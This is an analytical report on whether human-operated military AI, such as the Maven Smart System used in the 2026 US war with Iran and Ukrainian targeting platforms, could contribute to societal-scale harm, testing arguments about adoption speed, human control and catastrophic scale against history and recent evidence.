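# Whether human-operated military AI can create societal-scale risk

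## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgment, such as reading satellite images, sifting intercepted messages, proposing targets, planning supply or guiding a drone. Most of it today advises people or helps them operate weapons, and a person approves each use of force. The question here is whether these human-operated systems can still contribute to a societal-scale disaster. This is separate from the more familiar question about "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

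### What the systems do

Militaries have long automated parts of their work. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces this back to the sound-seeking torpedoes of the Second World War, which needed no guidance after launch. In the first Gulf War, the US military planned its logistics with a program called DART. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had paid back 30 years of spending on AI.

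The best public view of current practice comes from the US war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. The main platform in that war is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for combining intelligence and preparing targets. It draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, and it runs Claude, Anthropic's language model. The software screens incoming data, and human analysts then verify and interpret what it passes on. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Brennan also describes a use of AI outside the bombing, which cut the time for getting threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes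 to two or three seconds.

Other uses are more routine but probably matter as much to the people who run a war. Sky News Arabia's *مسؤول أميركي*, summarising reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, also lists assessing bomb damage, managing munitions and spare parts, and matching weapons to targets.

Ukraine's own version, the Avengers platform, analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. People still validate the targets and decide where scarce munitions go. In the drones themselves, AI mostly helps them navigate through jamming and, in the last stretch of flight, stay on a target the operator has already picked.

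### From detection to strike

All of this software fits into a procedure that existed before it. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a target that planners know about in time goes into the day's plan ("deliberate" targeting), while one that turns up too late for the plan goes through "dynamic" targeting. The dynamic procedure has six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain:

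1. **Find.** Sensors detect something that might be a target.
2. **Fix.** Analysts confirm what it is and where it is, precisely enough to attack it.
3. **Track.** Sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, the analysts go back to fixing it, or even to finding it.
4. **Target.** Staff choose the desired effect and the weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and obtain approval.
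5. **Engage.** The order goes to whoever operates the weapon.
6. **Assess.** Sensors and analysts work out what the strike did.

The Air Force notes that the fourth step can take the longest because it has so many requirements. Staff can shorten it by running parts of it alongside other steps, and an aircraft that both detects and attacks may complete it without a lengthy approval process.

By the time an officer says yes or no, the first three steps of this sequence have determined which objects the officer sees and what label each one has. Software that only screens and sorts never fires anything, but it can still shape the decision a great deal.

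### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use three phrases to describe a person's role. A person is *in the loop* if the system can attack only after that person approves the attack. A person is *on the loop* if the system selects and attacks targets by itself while that person supervises and can interrupt it. People are *out of the loop* if the system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without human approval, supervision or intervention.

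Avengers keeps people in the loop. Ukraine's Octopus, a drone that hunts incoming Russian drones, does not need human approval for each interception, so the people in charge of it are at most on the loop. The argument for this is that in a mass drone attack, waiting for a person to approve every shot could lead to more deaths than it prevents. In this report, human-operated military AI means systems where a person decides on each use of force or steers the weapon directly. This excludes Octopus, as well as the automatic guns that dozens of navies carry against missiles, whenever those guns fire without individual approval.

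A recent case shows where the boundary lies. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile outlet Meduza of an investigation by *The New York Times*, describes how Ukrainian specialists think the drone worked. An operator programs it to fly to a chosen place, here the gas station. As it approaches, an onboard computer looks for a kind of object its developers trained it to recognise, such as a propane tank, and picks the final target. This drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

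The evidence for autonomy is fairly good, though almost all of it comes from the Ukrainian side. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars each. The data was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code that listed what to attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the modules from photographs. *The New York Times* photographed the wreckage of two other drones, so the evidence about the fatal one comes from Ukrainian experts' reports.

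People chose the gas station, so War on the Rocks (2026), an outlet for defence analysis, went too far in describing the drone as a weapon with no human involvement. But they did not choose the object at the gas station, whereas the operator of an ordinary AI-assisted drone picks the target before the software locks on. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her claim is limited to Russian drones, and a UN report had already suggested in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control.

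### How large is "societal-scale"?

The phrase "societal-scale risk" comes from the literature on AI risk. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of such risks, uses it for harm to an entire society as opposed to harm to individual people. It also counts harm to individuals once it is widespread enough, but gives no numerical threshold. The taxonomy sorts harms into six types by asking about a technology's creators. If no unified group is accountable for the technology, the type is diffusion of responsibility. If a group is accountable but did not expect a major impact on society, the type is impacts bigger than expected. If it expected a major impact but not a substantial risk, the type is impacts worse than expected. If it expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm to anyone, the type is wilful indifference. If it intended harm, the type is criminal weaponisation, or state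 weaponisation if the group was acting for a state. State weaponisation includes AI that states use in war, civil war or law enforcement.

None of the five questions is about whether the AI escaped human control, so a targeting system that does exactly what its government wants can fall under the sixth type. Military AI can also fall elsewhere in the tree. For example, an early-warning program that was not built to hurt anyone but helps start a war by mistake looks more like an impact that was worse than expected.

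A numerical threshold has to come from research on global catastrophes. In an early and influential definition quoted by Maas and colleagues, Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic thought that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would. Maas and colleagues set their own threshold between those two death tolls, at one million or more deaths across several parts of the world, caused by one event or a linked series lasting from minutes to a few years. They acknowledge that any such threshold is contestable.

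The threshold of a million deaths is high. The bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 214,000 people, about a fifth of that number. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a US-based human rights group's count that the Iran war had caused more than 1,700 civilian deaths. A million is nearly 600 times as many. AI has not demonstrably caused harm near that scale in any war, so the whole dispute is about what could happen.

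The definition is also narrow. It requires deaths in several regions, so it might exclude the destruction of a single country, however many people died. It also counts only deaths, so it would exclude a population's loss of self-government to a regime with obedient machines. Societal-scale harm therefore needs a somewhat wider definition: either a million or more deaths within several years, even if they all occur in one society, or the loss of a society's ability to govern itself. If the deaths spread over several regions, the harm is also a global catastrophe in the stricter sense.

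### Causing a catastrophe and making one likelier

A technology can contribute to a catastrophe without being its sole cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war that would kill 100 million people has a 1 per cent chance of breaking out in a given year, and that faster and more confident machine advice raises the chance to 1.1 per cent. That increase adds 100,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 100 million). If the war came, no AI system would have killed anyone by itself, and historians would blame the governments and the weapons.

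The same arithmetic applies if AI reduces the risk. If better intelligence made leaders less prone to panic and the chance fell to 0.9 per cent, AI would save the same expected number of lives. If armies using AI fought a war that killed a million people, that alone would not show that AI had made things worse. That depends on whether the war would have been less likely, or smaller, without AI. This comparison is hard to make even in hindsight, which is one reason to be suspicious of confident claims on either side.

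### The case for low risk

There is a respectable argument that human-operated military AI adds little to such dangers. Set out in full, it has three premises:

1. **Pace.** Armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for people to see its dangers and correct them.
2. **Control.** A system that people operate does only what they intend, and they can stop it.
3. **Scale.** Societal-scale harm would need either loss of control or a weapon of new destructive power.

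The argument to be tested has two premises, that people remain in control of human-operated AI and that software that sorts images is not a new kind of bomb. Its conclusion is that human-operated AI does not add materially to the risk of societal-scale harm, and that there would be time to react if that began to change.

This is a reconstruction. Different people hold different parts of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

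Much of the premise about pace appears in Maas and colleagues, who expected technical and logistical problems to slow adoption in many militaries over the next decade. They argue that every military technology meets operational, organisational and cultural barriers, and that AI adds some of its own, such as the poor fit between defence procurement and the way software companies work. Scarce computing power and expertise limit its spread, and accidents with early systems tend to make militaries less enthusiastic. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who thought that most military uses were still at an early stage and would be in areas like logistics and training. But Maas and colleagues did not mean this forecast to reassure. In the same chapter they warn that existing capabilities could alter the international military landscape even without further breakthroughs.

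The control premise has official backing. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Iran war, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He repeated the point at a Pentagon briefing in April, and his spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, described the AI to Manson as tools to assist human experts. Cooper's statement is about who makes the decision. An official could truthfully say that humans decide without having evidence for what the premise also requires, which is that the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one and has a real chance to stop the bad one.

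An analysis of autonomous weapons supports the scale premise. Maas and colleagues concluded that most, if not all, near-term autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a million deaths "in isolation", and software that only advises would seem even less likely to do so. The other half of the premise, that catastrophe otherwise requires loss of control, is closer to a habitual assumption in the field than to a thesis anyone defends. Critch and Russell observe that most research papers on societal-scale risk have concentrated on a single misaligned system, meaning one whose goals diverge from those of its makers, and they disagree with that focus. Maas and colleagues see a significantly higher potential for catastrophe where AI is combined with nuclear weapons.

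The premises about control and scale support the argument for the systems that armies have now, and the premise about pace extends it to the systems they will have in a few years. If the pace premise is false, the argument still covers present systems, but if the scale premise is false, the whole argument fails, since people in full control of ordinary weapons could then do the damage. The argument also relies on the claim that autonomous weapons could not cause a catastrophe "in isolation". That may well be true, but the conclusion requires that military AI cannot make a catastrophe more likely, which does not follow.

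### The case that war has outrun judgment

The opposite view has received much more favourable press coverage. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, said at the start of the Iran war that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports his comparison with the Second World War and Vietnam, when moving from reconnaissance to bombing could take up to six months. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that, six months after Jones's remark, critics told a hearing in Washington that targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate it. Vision of Humanity cites a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and says Cooper seemingly confirmed that US forces reached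 it.

Cooper did not confirm that. He was describing processing time when he said that processes which used to take hours or days now take seconds. The strike figures work out to longer intervals. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one about every four minutes. These are averages for a whole force with many people working in parallel, and planners may have approved some of the first day's targets long before the war. The averages therefore do not show how long any one person looked at any one target, which is what matters. The slogan is also older than the technology. Newcastle University (2026) traces "bombing at the speed of thought" to the historian Nick Cullather in 2003.

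A more careful version of the argument appears in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), in which former officials said that the systems largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, added that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. On this account, every strike might pass review, and leaders could still misjudge whether another thousand strikes would achieve anything.

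### What would count as evidence

Strong evidence against the pace premise would be an armed force putting AI into wide use within months or a few years, before testing the system properly or while knowing it had serious faults. Rapid purchases alone would not be enough, because armies buy many things they barely use. One slow programme would not be enough to uphold the premise if a rival was moving fast.

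Experiments can test the control premise. If trained operators regularly accept wrong recommendations that they had the information to reject, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, approval is weaker protection than it looks. Wartime records could show the same weakness if reviews lasted only a few seconds or several people approved the same mistake. Records of operators often rejecting bad proposals and stopping strikes in time would support the premise, and would count equally against the claim that war now moves too fast for human judgment.

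One could refute the scale premise, as worded, by showing that there is a route to a million deaths, or to the end of a society's self-government, that uses existing weapons and leaves people in command throughout. For example, leaders might believe a false warning, or a government that wants to kill that many people might find it easier with AI. Showing that the risk is high would also require some reason to think that AI makes such a route more likely than before.

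## What studies of military innovation say about speed

The claim that armed forces adopt technology slowly can refer to any of four events: invention; first fielding, when a first unit receives the technology in working order; wide adoption, when most of the units that could use it have it; and a change in how the force fights, with formations, training and rules built around the technology. These events can be months or decades apart. The claim is reassuring only if the slow part comes before the danger begins.

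### Aircraft carriers, 1918 to 1944

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), British admirals were better than anyone else at using battleships, and they valued the carrier almost entirely for carrying planes that could spot targets for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a floating airfield with its own striking power.

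Even so, the Americans took a long time to act on the idea. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) traces the delay year by year. In a 1929 exercise, planes from the carrier *Saratoga* took the defenders of the Panama Canal completely by surprise. In 1932, planes from the *Lexington* carried out a successful mock attack on Pearl Harbor. The official evaluations of both exercises focused on operational shortcomings, and Admiral Ernest King still warned against using carriers for sustained strikes in his 1939 guidance. When Japan attacked in December 1941, the US Navy had seven carriers, but its doctrine still treated them as support for the battle line.

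Japan then crippled the Pacific Fleet's battleships, which left the carriers as the main offensive weapon. In the battles of 1942 the carriers sailed singly or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and unreliable control of their fighters, and the Navy lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet*. King's staff circulated analyses of the failures in March 1943. The Pacific Fleet issued new doctrine in the middle of the year, and by early 1944 Task Force 58 was operating several carriers as one force.

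It took 26 years to get from the invention to the new way of fighting, but the last step took a little over a year from the losses of October 1942. The same case can therefore be used to argue that militaries are slow or that they are fast, depending on which period is quoted.

The measured speed of adoption depends just as much on the chosen starting point. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) contrasts the submarine, which navies took up quickly, with electricity, which took decades to spread through armed forces. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet got wireless sets in 1900, and by 1914 it had a patchy global network. Radio, an application of electricity, took 26 years counted from the discovery but 14 counted from first fielding, about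 the same as the submarine's 13. Radio was slow to spread to other users, however, and Germany did not fit out its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

### Who pushes, and what gets in the way

Two older explanations of military change disagree about who drives it. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in the 1980s that armed forces rarely reform themselves in peacetime, and that civilian leaders who fear losing a war make them do it. Stephen Rosen replied that senior officers drive reform by creating new career paths so that younger officers who understand the new methods get promoted. There is evidence for both. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. One scholar whom Ding and Dafoe quote thinks that completing the integration took a world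 war, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson. The carrier reforms of 1943, however, came from admirals. Both routes are slow in peacetime, since either politicians have to take an interest or a generation of officers has to rise through the ranks, but war speeds up both.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) focuses more on what hinders military innovation than on who pushes for it. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, states face a financial hurdle and an organisational one. A state must be able to afford to buy or build the technology, which depends on the technology's unit cost and on whether civilian firms already make something similar. Its military must also be able to absorb the innovation, which is hard if the innovation disturbs what the force regards as its main job or lowers the standing of an elite group such as fighter pilots.

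A force can acquire a new technology without learning to use it well. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but only Prussia worked out how to combine them to move an army quickly. Aircraft carriers are hard both to acquire and to use well, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

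When Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018, he expected software that analyses drone footage, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, to be comparatively easy to adopt because it does not threaten prestigious jobs. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US military did not fund the X-47B for production, which he attributed to bureaucratic resistance.

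The organisational hurdle is difficult to measure in advance. Horowitz tested his theory partly on the spread of suicide bombing among terrorist groups, using a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected that a group's size would have been a better measure. If nobody can tell how flexible an organisation is until it has succeeded or failed, the theory is more useful for explaining speed afterwards than for forecasting it.

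### Inventing, spreading and copying

A country that is good at inventing technology can still be bad at using it. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of national power give too much weight to novel advances and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) cites the Soviet Union as a precedent, where the CIA concluded in 1969 that the average technology in use was not on a par with that of the United States or Western Europe in any major branch of industry. Ding thinks China has a similar deficit today.

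Ding and Dafoe had already applied this reasoning to armed forces. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning it keeps improving, has many uses, and brings its full benefits only when other things change around it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial dynamo, when owners had rearranged their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its most consequential military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They think other writers mistake rapid progress in a field for rapid adoption by armies.

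This is the best scholarly support for the pace premise, but it rests on one historical case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and they cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have brought benefits sooner. More importantly, the 2050s date is for the largest effects across whole armed forces, so it can't be used to predict when a single headquarters will start relying on a machine's advice.

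Horowitz thought AI could spread quickly between countries, provided that the military versions stayed close to commercial ones. Ding and Dafoe disagree because acquiring a technology is only the start of adopting it, just as buying one dynamo does not electrify a military. Much of the disagreement arises because Horowitz is describing first fielding in many countries, while Ding and Dafoe are describing wide adoption within each one. They could both be right, in which case many armed forces would own AI tools but few would have learned to use them well.

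Copying the best weapons has become harder. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Imperial Germany, which built a match for the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with modern China, which has struggled to match American fighter jets, and attributes the difference to the greater complexity of modern weapons. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code, at which the millions of lines in a modern fighter would contain thousands of defects. But a rival does not always need an equal copy, because a cheap system that works fairly well may be dangerous enough.

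Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that commercial success with AI will carry over to war. Current AI automates prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. People still have to supply good data and decide what matters. Companies can do both because they work among stable institutions, with shared standards and enforceable agreements. In war, the enemy hides and deceives, past examples are few, and people on the same side disagree about their aims. Lindsay therefore expects AI to work best on stable, well-defined problems, such as logistics and administration.

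Lindsay also revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on software for Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, and nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. If Parnas was right, the chance to correct a system depends on how often people use it under real conditions, and slow procurement can't replace that use.

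### The record of American optimism

Forecasts of military revolutions have a poor record. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026, *Texas National Security Review*) collects American examples. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before cancelling it in 2021. Reagan's missile defence programme cost tens of billions of dollars and put no defensive weapons into service. Lin blames wishful thinking, a "can-do" military culture, and managers who have to promise a lot to keep their funding.

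Lin finds the opposite error over longer periods, when people underestimate what a technology will do. The tendency to overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term is known as Amara's law. GPS is an example. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation project that became GPS because its users had not formally established a need for it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, but the US military now worries that it depends on GPS too much.

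Lin reports mixed results for AI. The US Air Force uses it to predict part failures in more than 3,000 aircraft. But an experimental program for recognising missiles, trained on views from one angle, was right only about 25 per cent of the time when the angle and the number of missiles changed. It assigned 90 per cent confidence to its wrong answers.

Lin chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Measuring that would require comparing promises with results for every programme begun in some period. Moreover, the rail gun failed because of problems with heat and electrical power, which are much less of an obstacle to software.

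### Does delay lead to correction?

In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) argues persuasively that moving slowly protects armies from their own mistakes. In the 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions into "Pentomic" battle groups for a nuclear battlefield. The groups were too small for prolonged combat, and the experiment left the Army less ready for nearly a decade. Plummer wants the Pentagon to put off any reorganisation around AI until the technology has proved reliable.

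In this example, delay protects the army's own readiness. The pace premise also requires somebody to notice a danger to society and somebody with authority to act on it. The US Navy had nine years to respond after a successful mock air attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932, but the Japanese attack in 1941 still caught it unprepared.

Nuclear missiles with several independently aimed warheads are a worse case. The United States deployed them in the early 1970s, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called them the last frontier of American advantage. The Soviet Union soon had its own. As Lin explains, each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. This danger remains even though officials have understood it for decades.

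Harm can also occur while a technology is only partly adopted. At Tannenberg in 1914, some forty years after armies began using electric power, the Russian army had few communications sets and too few people who could encrypt messages. The Germans obtained its marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Slow adoption did not protect the Russians, though poor communications were not the only cause of their defeat.

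Horowitz expects decision-support systems to spread easily because they do not disturb the organisation. An army can therefore install one and leave its review procedures as they were, with the same number of lawyers and analysts checking a much larger flow of proposals. Those procedures include useful safeguards, such as the no-strike list and the legal check, but they were designed for a slower flow, and buying the software does not force anyone to redesign them. Plummer's advice has this weakness, because Plummer recommends using AI now for intelligence analysis, which feeds the choice of targets, while leaving the organisation alone. Plummer does, though, also want independent testers to try to break any system before it enters a kill chain.

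### Why AI may not repeat the old lag

Wars have often sped up the adoption of military innovations. In Vietnam, American soldiers fitted trucks with scavenged armour and machine guns to protect convoys, long before the Army formally accepted such vehicles in Iraq. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) thinks AI has made this kind of speed normal. Early laser-guided bombs spent years in trials or niche roles, whereas armed forces now field AI within months. Kreps describes four routes to adoption: official programmes, trials during exercises, unofficial use by individual units, and updates to systems already at war. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, released changes within days. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it.

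Kreps concludes that the gap between technical possibility and doctrine has shrunk from years to months. The examples support the narrower claim that the time from invention to first fielding has shrunk while doctrine and training still lag behind, a lag that worries Kreps. A handful of cases also cannot establish how widely or how well armed forces use these tools.

One of Kreps's examples suggests how long a correction can take. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through Telegram and WhatsApp because the apps were convenient, even though they leaked data about who was communicating. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024. If soldiers began relying on Telegram when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, this simple fix took about two and a half years.

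### Software and hardware

The theories mostly agree that large and complex hardware, such as carriers and stealth aircraft, spreads slowly, because few countries can afford it, copying it is hard, and learning to fight with it takes years. An autonomous combat aircraft with the performance of a modern fighter would probably spread slowly too. Cheap drones are also hardware, but far more countries can afford them, and the guidance software that Ukraine adds to them can change much faster than the airframe.

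Software should reach its first users quickly, especially where civilian firms have already built it and no powerful group of officers feels threatened. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, but Horowitz notes that running one takes far less. Secrecy rules, certification and testing may still slow adoption. Using the software well should take longer, because that requires good data, trained staff and new procedures. Quick updates can fix a fault in days, but they can also give every user an untested change at once.

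The pace premise is therefore most plausible for expensive autonomous weapons and least plausible for decision-support software, which makes up much of human-operated military AI. Some of the worst outcomes would not require wide adoption, since use by one early-warning centre or one leader's staff could be enough. The theories could overstate the danger from software, because early fielding would be much less worrying if armed forces revised their training, staffing and review rules as fast as they installed new systems.

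## How fast armed forces have adopted AI since 2017

The record since 2017 mostly fits the expectation that armed forces adopt software faster than autonomous weapons. Nearly all the public evidence is American or Ukrainian, and the best-documented case is Maven.

### Maven's first nine years

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. The journalist Katrina Manson gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Maven was meant to help analysts by using computer vision, software that picks out objects such as vehicles and people in images.

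American forces were using Project Maven's software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, eight months after the project's launch. That date comes from Manson's book *Project Maven*, which *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on in investigating the early strikes. In October 2019, during the raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

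Shabibi also reports that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived in Somalia. This is weak evidence against the software, because the number of strikes that used it is classified and other things may have changed at the same time. The Syrian case supports the narrower claim that, two years into the programme, a machine detection could already lead to a deadly strike. The public did not learn of Maven's part in that strike until 2026.

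Google, the original contractor, declined to renew its contract in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, had wanted Google to build a digital map on which an officer could click a dot, take its coordinates and target it. Palantir took Google's place and built the map, which became the Maven Smart System.

Its first big test came in 2022, when American officers in Europe used it to find Russian forces in Ukraine and passed what they found to the Ukrainians. Manson says the AI was not very good at first, because nobody had adapted it to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The officers gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. This supports the pace premise, because users noticed a fault and fixed it within days.

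By 2024 the Maven Smart System was saving a great deal of labour in military exercises. The Center for Strategic and International Studies explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to the assessment, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison does not include error rates for either group.

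Use then grew very quickly. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, four times as many as in March 2024. A senior official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The early figures are uncertain, because Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven already had "tens of thousands" of users (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, a Reuters story published by Newsmax, 2026). Even so, use has clearly grown, and the Marine Corps told its units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts from 1 October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

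A hundred thousand Maven accounts cover only about 3 per cent of the department's nearly three million people. Many users never choose a target, and staff also use Maven for supply chains, force readiness and budgets.

The US military adopted Maven before making it a "program of record". Such a program has its own line in the defence budget, and the armed services organise training and maintenance around it. The image-analysis part of Maven got this status in 2023. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Maven Smart System only on 9 March 2026, after the war with Iran had begun, with a deadline at the end of September. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop, in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), that Maven had succeeded because it had very little structure, and that this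 was also why it had no formalised training.

Depending on which date one picks, then, Maven took eight months to adopt or nine years.

### How many targets a day?

A Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), reports that US forces could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. That would be a more than fiftyfold increase, but the figures seem to come from one unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson interviewed for her book.

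The language model speeds up the work around finding targets in images, but does not find them itself. CSIS describes officers asking questions in ordinary language, and software that searches thousands of detections for patterns over time and helps develop possible courses of action.

US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 342 a day, which is less than 7 per cent of the claimed processing capacity. After three weeks the campaign had settled at between 300 and 500 strikes a day, according to a CSIS count in *AI at War* (2026), an AFP story published by Newsmax. Something other than the speed of the software must therefore have limited the bombing, possibly aircraft, munitions, a shortage of worthwhile targets or the judgment of commanders.

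Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* attributes a rate of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour to the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. If sustained around the clock, that rate would produce 24,000 recommendations a day, or about 70 for every target struck.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets. Manson is more careful, saying in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the pace of the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI". If the old limit was under 100 a day, US forces could have struck at most 3,800 targets in the same period, so AI might account for a tripling of strikes. It can't account for a fiftyfold rise, because strikes didn't increase that much.

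### "AI-first"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force in all its parts. The strategy called for "re-inventing" how the military operates, not just adding AI to existing ways of working.

So far, it is easier to see where the department has added AI than where it has reinvented its work around AI. A month before the strategy, Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots. It began with Google's Gemini and now also has models from OpenAI and xAI. Staff can use it for research and formatting documents, among other things. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that new purchasing methods have cut the time for choosing a supplier from months to days.

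Software has its own obstacles. Stanley acknowledges that it may take up to 18 months for a system to get the security approval it needs to run on military networks. Officials told Harper that computing power was one of their biggest problems, since the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. By August, Congress had not approved the $4.2 billion the Pentagon wanted for its own data centres. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter calls American military adoption "still in its infancy", which is a fair description of the force as a whole.

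Yet one component, Anthropic's Claude, went from announcement to use in war in under sixteen months. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks, and US forces used it against Iran from the start of the war. Removing it proved harder. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had depended on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch to another, because connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work.

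That dispute suggests how long it can take to remove an AI model that armed forces already use. The government wanted the model removed, for reasons unrelated to any fault in it, and still gave itself six months. If officers discovered a dangerous flaw during a war, they could stop using the model at once, but they would lose the speed they had come to rely on.

### Thousands promised, hundreds delivered

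Most of the money goes to hardware. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request had $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones and $1.2 billion for software. (The headline in Tom's Hardware treats the whole $13 billion as investment in Maven, which is a mistake.)

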